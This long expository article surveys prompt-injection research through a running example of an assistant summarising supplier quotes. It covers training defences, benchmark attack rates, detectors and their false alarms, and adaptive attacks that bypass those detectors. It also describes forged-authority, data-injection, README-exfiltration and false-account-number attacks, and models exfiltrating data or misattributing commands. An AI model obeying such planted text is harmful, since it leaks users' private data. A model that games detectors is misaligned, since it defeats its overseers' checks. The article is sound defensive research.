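Vendors can patch the software around a model, but they have to train the model itself to make it harder to mislead. Training can make the model strongly favor the user's request over a command in a file, so that it is unlikely to make the attacker's tool call, but it does not add the enforced boundary that the architecture lacks.

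### How developers train the preference

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in the context, and developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. Codex's order of system, developer, user and assistant is one such ranking, and text from tools normally ranks below the user. In a typical training example, the owner asks for a summary of a supplier quote that contains an added command to look for tax records. The correct answer is whatever the model would have produced without that command. Other examples contain no conflict, such as a developer's instruction to answer in French followed by a user's question about delivery times. Without these, the model might learn to ignore lower-ranked text altogether.

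The hierarchy ranks text by the channel through which it arrives, whoever wrote it, so a stranger's CLAUDE.md would get the user's rank.

StruQ, short for structured queries, puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate, marked parts of the prompt. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes StruQ as supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model a correct answer and adjust its weights to make that answer more likely. For the supplier quotes, the instruction part would hold the owner's request, the data part would hold a quote with an injected command, and the correct answer would be an ordinary summary of the prices.

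*LTBD* (2026) describes a training set built this way. Half of the examples stay unchanged, and the rest receive one of three kinds of injection if they contain any outside data. On the open model Qwen2.5-7B, StruQ training cut the attack success rate from 94% to 1.4% on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, but only from 51% to 24% on the CyberSecEval2 benchmark. The model's answer-quality score on AlpacaFarm also fell, from 37.7% to 33.5%.

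SecAlign trains on pairs of answers instead of single ones. Both answers respond to the same quote with the same injected command. The preferred answer summarises the prices, and the rejected answer starts looking for the tax file. Methods of this kind often use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β[log(G/G₀) − log(B/B₀)]).

G is the probability that the model gives the good answer, and B is the probability that it gives the bad one. G₀ and B₀ are these probabilities before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in the probabilities affect the loss. *SecPO* (2026), a later method of the same type, sets β to 0.1. At the start, G/G₀ and B/B₀ are both 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, σ gives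 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. Further training can widen the gap, but σ never reaches 1, and the bad answer never becomes impossible.

*SecPO* also strengthens the attacks during training. It starts with 19,157 pairs that contain simple injections, then searches for wording that works better against the current version of the model, with up to 240 trials. Developers can reuse the resulting attacks to train other models, including larger ones. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the separation that the earlier methods produce is tied to the styles of injection in their training data. SecPO's approach may help with this weakness.

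Reinforcement learning supplies no model answer. The assistant carries out the whole task several times, and software scores each run. He and colleagues give the usual score as

reward = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the assistant completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. A run that produces the summary and leaves the tax file alone earns 1. A run that sends the file earns 0, and so does one that stops at the third quote and refuses to continue.

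The training method then compares the runs with each other. Suppose two of eight runs earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful run scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure scores about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the successful runs more likely and the steps in the failed runs less likely.

A single score for the whole run gives little information about which step went wrong. The assistant may have read two quotes correctly before it searched for the tax file, but the score penalises every step. *SecOPD* (2026) avoids this by scoring each token. The model being trained reads the quote with the injection, while a copy of the original model reads the clean quote and rates each token the first model produces. The copy would presumably assign a very low probability to a search for tax records and a fairly high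 one to a call to open the fourth quote, so the training can correct only the search.

### Why more training attacks can give a weaker defence

Writing thousands of varied injections by hand is impractical, so developers often train a second model to generate attacks and then train the assistant on the ones that succeed. In November 2026, He and colleagues from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH tested whether a more successful attacking model supplies better training material.

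One comparison tested two existing methods of training an attacking model, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairings and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The results were closer against Llama 3.1 8B, where PISmith succeeded on 27% of the pairings with 1,783 injections and RL-Hammer on 25% with 1,671.

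The team then trained both models on each collection, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. It tested them on 40 pairings from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks not used in training. Two of the attacks were adaptive, with about 250 attempts at each pairing. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
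|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Each of the 40 pairings counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the differences in the last three rows amount to only one or two pairings and could easily be chance. The difference in the first row is much larger, at 19 successful attacks against 11. The results show that thousands of extra attacks can bring no clear benefit, but not that larger collections are generally worse.

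He and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse, in which an attacking model finds one trick that works and keeps repeating it. For instance, it might keep pretending that the user's task is already finished. Both methods include some incentive for variety, but they measure variety by wording, so the attacking model can satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences. An assistant trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

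To check this explanation, the team had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection, and reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. Another language model graded, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained injections from a separate attack. If the attacking models had kept discovering new strategies, the grades should have risen as the team collected more injections. The grades for RL-Hammer levelled off near 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama, and those for PISmith stopped improving early or declined. This supports the explanation, although the grades depend on a language model's judgement and on a single outside attack.

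PIPETTE, the team's own method, rewards the attacking model for new strategies. A successful injection earns a bonus of 1 minus the grade for how well the known strategies explain it, so a familiar trick with a grade of 0.9 earns 0.1 and an unusual one with a grade of 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed injections earn no bonus. The method regularly updates the list of known strategies, so repeating a new strategy soon earns less. PIPETTE's grades eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

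In AgentDojo tests, adaptive attacks succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time against assistants trained with PIPETTE. PIPETTE also changes how the assistant learns from the attacks, using token-by-token scoring similar to SecOPD's, so these rates do not show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

The change in scoring matters because training a model to resist injection can make it less useful. Before this training, Llama completed 40% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. It completed 15% and 16% after supervised fine-tuning on the two existing collections, and 30% and 26% after reinforcement learning. An assistant that often abandons its tasks will also abandon some of the attacker's, so a low attack success rate is only meaningful alongside the assistant's task completion rate. He and colleagues report that PIPETTE kept the completion rate close to that of the untrained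 models.

### Success rates for current models

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, reports the latest results for a leading commercial model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in the study. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 66% when the attacker had the full budget. The attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that more capable models help attackers as well as defenders.

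In October, OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on its instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect injections, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). One in 10,000 direct attacks therefore succeeded, compared with roughly one in 35 indirect injections. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads other people's documents.

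Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives much more detail about its tests. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But the Opus 5 card is still useful for understanding what such figures measure.

One test of indirect injection is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. Participants in a competition tried to find attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The attackers' goals included stealing private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. The benchmark measures how likely an attacker is to succeed within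 a given number of attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Claude Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 2.6% at fifteen attempts, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, while its rivals' public services may have included some, so this difference does not obviously favour Anthropic. The benchmark's attacks came from a competition that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which puts that model at a disadvantage because some of the attacks were found by people trying to break it.

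### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Opus 5, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is 0.2%. The chance that fifteen attempts all fail is 0.998^15, or about 0.970, so the chance of at least one success is about 3.0%. The reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The same calculation gives 7.2% for Opus 4.8 and 38% for GPT 5.6 Sol, but the reported figures are 5.5% and 20.0%.

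The likely reason is that failures cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose attacks never succeeded in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeeded 5.5% of the time in the last one. The average success rate across all scenarios would be 5.5%/28, or 0.2%. With fifteen attempts per scenario, the chance of at least one success in the weak scenario would be 57%, for an average of 57%/28, or 2.0%. This example reproduces both of Opus 5's figures, though many less extreme distributions of failures would too.

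An average of 0.2% could therefore hide a much higher risk in one type of task. If that task is summarising supplier quotes, the owner faces the higher risk every time they do it. Clustering also gives an attacker a reason to look for the weak scenario instead of repeating the same attack elsewhere.

The number of successful attacks also depends on how many documents are hostile. At a success rate of 0.2%, a million documents would produce 2,000 successful attacks if every document contained an injection, but hardly any real collection is entirely hostile. The next table assumes that attacks are independent and as effective as the average one in Gray Swan's benchmark.

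| Hostile documents in a million | Expected successful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 86% |

One person may never give an assistant a million documents, but a large company could, and the customers of a popular assistant together surely do. Their assistants may also all fail in the same way. Anthropic notes that one text on a public web page can compromise any assistant that reads it, so an attacker who finds a text that works can use it against thousands of people.

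### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who revise their attacks. For coding and for computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, it used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that automatically searches for successful attacks, with 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsing, it used professional testers' attacks, with ten attempts at each scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All figures are for models that reason at length before acting.

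| Setting | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

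The safeguards for coding and computer use inspect what tools return before the model acts on it. The browsing test used Anthropic's auto mode, which adds a second check that can block dangerous tool calls.

Successful attacks were clearly clustered in the computer-use results. Without safeguards, every success came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. If attempts had succeeded independently at the overall rate of 0.54%, about nine scenarios would have been broken within 200 tries each. The model was therefore quite vulnerable in that scenario and appeared safe in the other 13.

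In coding, by contrast, Opus 5 failed at least once in almost a third of the scenarios. The attacker may have been at a disadvantage there, because Anthropic had optimised it against earlier models before using it on Opus 5. For computer use, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly on the test cases.

A model that resists injection well in one kind of task can do badly in another. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 0.45% in coding but 29.7% in browsing, while Claude Sonnet 5's rates were 0.31% and 0.93%. Longer reasoning didn't have a consistent effect. It reduced Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 17.4% to 7.0%, but increased its rate in browsing from 17.8% to 31.5%. A defender choosing a model to work with local files would want results for that kind of work, with the same settings they plan to use.

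### Whether a low rate is enough

These figures are grounds for optimism. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate without safeguards fell by about 90% in all three settings. If the trend continued, injection might become a risk that people manage, like others they can't eliminate. For example, companies let employees open e-mail even though some will fall for a fraudulent message.

The Decoder considered the 0% result for browsing especially significant because OpenAI had conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But the result applies only with auto mode switched on, and 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small risk. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still show no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

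A low success rate may also be due more to weak attacks than to a resistant model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. The later Opus 4.8 failed in more than half of the coding scenarios in the July card, most likely because that test was harder. Anthropic has also retired an older benchmark because its models had almost perfect scores, and it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

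Adaptive attackers are the more serious problem. *SecOPD* notes that early studies overestimated robustness because they used fixed templates. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's e-mails, for example, rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 until an attacking model could revise them. Success also depends on how good the attacker is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, an existing attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the study's own method broke 6 with only 25 queries.

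Anthropic replies that its adaptive tests deliberately favor attackers, because a real attacker doesn't normally know the target's exact setup and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. That is fair for attacks on a stranger's computer, but an attacker can rehearse elsewhere, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation. The attacker would still have to guess the owner's request and the other files in the folder, and the vendor might notice the rehearsals.

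The optimistic view is therefore more convincing for crude attacks sent to many people than for a determined attacker who has chosen a target. A single successful attack can also do lasting harm, because although the owner can correct a bad summary, they cannot recall a tax file that the assistant has already sent.

Measures other than training can also lower the attack success rate. In the browsing test, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 with auto mode, compared with about 48 against Opus 5, which is better trained but was tested without auto mode.

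## Detecting injections by reading the text

Some of the safeguards in Anthropic's tests use text-based detection. Before the model acts on what a tool returns, software judges from the content alone whether the file, e-mail or web page contains an injection. For the supplier quotes, the check would run after the program opens the third quote and before it adds the text to the context. If the detector flags the quote, the program can drop it, remove the suspicious passage or ask the owner what to do.

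Developers can add a detector without changing the model or its tools, which makes it one of the easiest defences to adopt. But catching injections without also blocking ordinary files is hard, because those files vary so much.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest detectors search for fixed patterns, such as stock phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. A rule like this would catch the passage in the third quote only if the supplier had used a listed phrase. It would miss the same request in other words or another language. Rules can be better at detecting hidden text. Software can compare the colour of the type with that of the page, and an honest supplier has little reason to write in white on white. This check has to run on the original document, though, because extracting the text usually discards the colour.

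Developers train a classifier by showing a small language model many texts labelled as harmless or as injections, and adjusting it until it gives the injections higher scores. The program then raises an alert whenever a score passes a chosen threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard is a well-known example. A classifier can recognise a reworded command that resembles its training examples, so it would have a fair chance of catching an order to find and send a tax file. But Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that classifiers rely heavily on words typical of known attacks, so they flag harmless text that contains those words and miss attacks that don't.

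The form of the training examples also matters. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text an assistant receives. Liu ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model, which produced tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and repeated the calls. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied e-mails, tables and code.

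The table shows some of the results. The second column uses each detector's normal threshold. The other columns use a threshold at which 1% of harmless texts set off an alert.

| Detector | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
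| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which probably explains its excellent score on BIPIA. The data also included most of the attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught those attacks inside tool outputs no more often than attacks that weren't in its training data. Horizon-Labs shared no data with any of the benchmarks, but its developers trained it on text that looks like an assistant's input.

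False alarms can make a detector useless even if it catches many attacks. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change. At its normal threshold, it would have stopped 60% of AgentDojo tasks in which nothing malicious happened. Results vary so much with the form of the text that the owner of the supplier quotes would need to test the detector on real quotes before relying on any of these figures.

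A larger language model can act as a judge and use more of the text's meaning. Liu gave two judges the user's request and each tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. A judge that knows the user asked for a summary could recognise that a search for tax records does not belong, however politely the supplier phrased it. The judges caught 54–78% of injections on the two assistant benchmarks but at most 15% on BIPIA, where some attacks ask for an irrelevant task or a differently worded answer instead of an action. Both judges were small models, and a stronger one might do better. But a judge is also a language model reading the attacker's text, so the attacker can aim part of that text at the judge.

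*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, a system built on a model that only estimates whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. SONAR compares every sentence in the document with the user's request and with the sentences around it, then deletes the sentences that conflict with the request, along with closely related neighbours. For the third quote, this would ideally remove the passage about the tax file and keep the prices. Datta and colleagues report attack success rates near zero. The comparison model cannot carry out a command because it produces scores rather than text, but an attacker can still search for wording that scores well.

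### Tests that use the model's own reaction

A detector can also look for the effect of an injection on a model. DataSentinel (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests a document by telling a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adding the document. The document passes if the model repeats the key, but if the model starts looking for a tax file instead, the document presumably contains a command.

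A model that is vulnerable to injection makes a better detector than a resistant one, so the developers trained theirs to be more vulnerable than usual. The training alternates between improving the attacks against the current detector and adjusting the detector to catch them. They report that the detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of the existing attacks they tried. An earlier version of the method, which used an ordinary model, raised false alarms on up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of some attacks.

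DataSentinel works less well if the attacker wants the assistant to carry out the user's own task but get a different result. Suppose the third quote falsely states that a competitor has raised its prices. The quote contains no instructions for the detecting model to follow, so the model repeats the key and the quote passes.

Zhong and colleagues' system, Rennervate, detects injections using the attention weights of the assistant's own model. As the model writes its response, these weights tend to form a different pattern over injected commands than over ordinary content. A small classifier uses the weights to score every token in the document. Rennervate averages each score with those of the neighbouring tokens and raises an alert if a long enough run of tokens looks injected. The program can then delete that run and leave the rest of the document.

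In tests on five models, Rennervate outperformed 15 other defences. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the owner could use it with a model running on their own computer. If a company offers the model only over the internet, only the company could use it. Rennervate, too, would probably miss a false price, because the model is supposed to attend to prices.

### Why most alerts may be false

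Detectors usually look better in tests than in use, because attacks are much more common in tests than in real collections of files. Suppose a company checks a million files, 100 of which contain an injection. Its detector catches 95% of injections and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean files.

Of the 100 injected files, the detector flags 95. Of the 999,900 clean files, it flags 9,999. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

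95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%,

or about one in a hundred. The detector is still right about 99% of all files, but a program that never raised an alert would be right about 99.99%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) makes the related point that a detector with acceptable overall accuracy can be unfit for use if it blocks too much legitimate work.

Even if the detector caught all 100 injections, 99% of its alerts would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would make almost half of the alerts real, but such a low rate is difficult to confirm. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless τ-bench outputs, but a detector with a true rate of 0.2% would do the same about one time in twenty. At 0.2%, with the original detection rate, only one alert in 22 would be real.

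The share of alerts that are real also depends on which files the company checks. The next table uses the original detector and varies only how common injections are.

| Files with an injection | Real alerts per million files | False alarms per million files | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
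| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

A company could therefore make the same detector more useful by running it mainly on files from strangers, where attacks are presumably more common. For an individual, false alarms become a problem when the assistant has to read many files. If it looks through 100 clean files for last year's insurance letter, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. People who see this many warnings are likely to start dismissing them, much as Claude Code's users approve almost every permission request.

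### Malicious instructions in software documentation

Injections are especially hard to detect in software documentation because harmless files are also full of commands and web addresses. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, studied README files, which introduce a software project and explain how to install it. Their benchmark, ReadSecBench, contains 500 README files from different projects, 100 for each of five programming languages. They added an instruction to each file to send the user's private data elsewhere, and worded it to fit in with the installation steps.

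They then asked an assistant based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to follow the files. Up to 85% of attacks succeeded, meaning that the private data arrived at a server the researchers controlled. Attacks worked slightly better when the instruction was in a file that the README linked to, but success gradually fell when the assistant had to follow more than two links. Anthropic has replaced this model several times since, so the rate may be much lower for current assistants.

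The researchers also tested whether 12 scanners from the LLM Guard toolkit and six language models could tell the altered files from the originals. The table gives the share of files that some of these scanners and models flagged as unsafe.

| Detector | Ordinary README | Instruction in the README | Instruction in a linked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against executable code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
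| Rule against listed words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt-injection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the 12 scanners detected none of the attacks. Rules that flagged the attacks also flagged most ordinary documentation. Installation guides normally contain code, and the default list of forbidden words included "test" and "hello", so these false alarms are unsurprising. The scanner meant for prompt injection flagged 30% of the files in every group, so its alerts did not help identify the dangerous files.

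The judges did better than Kao and colleagues' overall conclusion suggests. Their only prompt was a short question about whether the file was safe, yet GPT-4o caught 90% of the instructions placed directly in the README, with no false alarms. All the judges did badly when the instruction was in a linked file. Kao and colleagues attribute this to poor reasoning about meaning, but the judges may have missed these instructions because they received only the README. Checking each file as the assistant opens it should help.

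People did not spot the instructions either. Fifteen participants reviewed three README files each, and none identified the planted instruction as a security risk, although in three of the 45 reviews they expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate. The researchers had asked them to comment on clarity, to learn what people notice during normal reading. All the participants came from one university. The result is good evidence that casual reading offers little protection, but security specialists looking for an attack might do much better.

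### Detectors against adaptive attackers

The tests so far used attacks that did not adapt to the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could revise their text after each failure. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Against adaptive attackers, the rate exceeded 90% for most of the twelve.

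The defences included several text detectors. Attacks got past Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's detector and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time. PIGuard may have done better partly because it flags more text in general, since it flagged 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs in Liu's tests. The team bypassed DataSentinel in every case, even though its developers had trained it against adaptive attacks. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

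Unlike these attackers, a dishonest supplier might not have plenty of computing power or be able to see the detector's suspicion score for each attempt. But anyone can download Prompt Guard and practise against it in private, so blocking access to the owner's detector would not help much.

Many of the successful injections were not obviously harmful. Some resembled routine notes about company policy, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many real notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some simple attacks.

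### When the attack is a false claim

All these methods look for text that tries to redirect the assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this view of prompt injection is too narrow, because an attacker can instead supply a false claim that would make the harmful action appropriate if it were true. In their example, an e-mail falsely says that the department head has approved a refund.

They base their account on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting, and describes each flow by five features. The theft of the tax file illustrates all of them:

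- The **sender** is whoever started the flow. Here it is the supplier, although the assistant may treat the request as the owner's.
- The **receiver** is the person who controls the outside address.
- The **subject**, whose information is at stake, is the owner.
- The **information type** is tax records.
- The **transmission principle** is the condition under which the flow is allowed. The owner authorised a summary of quotes and nothing else.

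If the owner asked the assistant to send the same file to an accountant, the flow would be appropriate. An attacker can therefore succeed by falsifying one feature of the flow, for instance by forging a message from the owner giving permission. The attacker can also influence the assistant's judgement of what is legitimate without falsifying any feature, perhaps by claiming that the owner will lose an important client if nobody replies.

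Using forged permission, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost every scenario. The same e-mails, unchanged, succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. Arguments about the user's interests rarely worked on Claude but succeeded in 79% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.2. The 79% figure is less reliable because the attacking model's arguments sometimes included a claim that the user had agreed, which broke the experiment's rules.

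#### What the classifiers missed

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 gave higher scores to the e-mails that claimed authority than to the paired e-mails that did not. Neither version contained the usual vocabulary of prompt injection.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen e-mail that claims authority than to a randomly chosen one from the other group. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

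Developers built these classifiers to recognise more familiar kinds of attack, and this result does not mean the classifiers failed at that task. Developers could probably train a classifier to recognise claims of authority, since the wording differs within each pair, but it would then flag true claims as well. If a true approval and a false one use exactly the same words, any detector whose only input is the e-mail must give them the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is 0.5.

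The correct response to the same e-mail could also depend on the user's request. The assistant should have replied in the condition where the user asked it to reply and confirm receipt, but not in the one where the user asked only for a summary of some e-mails.

#### A trained defence with worse judgement

SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected commands, made this judgement worse. When the user had authorised only reading, the SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B replied to 88% of the e-mails that claimed authority and 85% of the others. The ordinary model replied to about half. Both models almost always replied when the user had authorised replying.

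SecAlign also made the model less useful as a detector. In a separate test with 4,300 injections written by people, ordinary Llama and the SecAlign version both correctly sent nothing. But when the user asked them to flag suspicious content, ordinary Llama flagged 90% of the injections and the SecAlign version only 55%. A model that has learned to ignore injected commands may also stop reporting them. The attention gates that Shilov and colleagues tested had a similar side effect.

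Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training covered only obvious injections or assumed a setting in which no outside text should lead to an action. Their experiment compares one trained model with one untrained model, so it doesn't show that this kind of training always harms judgement.

#### The impossibility argument

Besides their proof about true and false approvals that look the same, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. Cryptographic signatures, company records and questions to the user can each settle certain kinds of claims, but the attacker can choose a claim that none of them covers.

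A text detector is in a worse position than the assistant, because it usually lacks the conversation, the records and any way to ask.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) points out that DataSentinel, by design, does not flag text that contains a false claim but no instruction. Such claims do not always mislead a model, and their effect seems to depend heavily on their quality. The paper cites a study by Thornton in which comments falsely stating that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. *ALIBI* (2026) found that false comments tailored to the code did consistently mislead such models.

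### Falsifying the facts an assistant relies on

An assistant may reasonably trust some parts of a tool's output more than others. When it reads an e-mail, the mail service supplies the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies agent data injection, in which the body imitates the parts that the service supplies. The model may then mistake text in the body for another e-mail from someone the user trusts.

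Suppose the third quote contains text formatted like the start of another file, with a competitor's name and an inflated price. The assistant might include that price in the summary as the competitor's quote. It would still be doing what the owner asked, but with a false figure.

As in SQL injection, the attacker imitates the punctuation that separates one piece of data from the next. A database accepts only the exact characters its grammar specifies, but a language model may also accept similar ones. Choi and colleagues found that models could treat punctuation as a real boundary even after software had escaped it. Across six models, attacks succeeded 31–43% of the time on structured records and 33–100% on web pages.

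When GPT-5.2 acted as an assistant, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injections succeeded 49% of the time. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 data injections, so adding it made no real difference to the success rate. These results suggest that a model can be very good at resisting injected instructions and still treat false information about where its data came from as true.

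Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the problem on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A user asked the assistant to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had recommended, and the attacker's comment imitated one from the maintainer. All three assistants asked for approval before running the command, but their explanations wrongly attributed it to the maintainer. A user who relied on the explanation would have had little reason to refuse.

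Removing the relevant punctuation from untrusted text cut the attacks' success rate on structured records to 3% or less. It also damaged web addresses and file names, and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%. Adding a random code to the name of each genuine field worked equally well in simple tests, with little or no loss of accuracy for most models. But in full assistant tasks, it only reduced the attacks' success rate from 49% to 29%. An attacker could still add a false entry to a list that the assistant was supposed to total.

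Sometimes the attacker does not need to imitate anything. *SPA* (2026) describes a case in which the assistant follows the user's intended steps but takes the destination of a payment from text the attacker controls. For example, if the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, a false account number is enough to redirect the money. The false number looks like any other account number, and every invoice is supposed to contain an account number.

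### The defense trilemma

Detectors that delete passages or rewrite a document promise to remove an attack and keep the useful content. *The Defense Trilemma* sets a mathematical limit on some systems of this kind. Its name refers to three properties that a wrapper might have: similar prompts receive similar rewrites (continuity), safe prompts pass through unchanged (utility preservation), and the model's output is safe for every prompt (completeness). A wrapper can have any two of these but not all three, provided that prompts form a connected space containing both safe and unsafe ones. The basic proof covers only a borderline prompt, but further results cover the prompts around it. If the harm score can change by at most L per unit of distance, and the wrapper can stretch distances by a factor of at most K, then a prompt at distance d from the borderline case has a score after rewriting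 of at least

T − L × K × d,

where T is the threshold for unsafe output. With T = 0.5, L = 2, K = 1 and d = 0.05, the score cannot fall below 0.4. That still counts as safe. Only if the harm score rises steeply enough near the threshold must the wrapper leave a whole region of prompts unsafe. The researchers observed such steep rises in two of the three models they tested.

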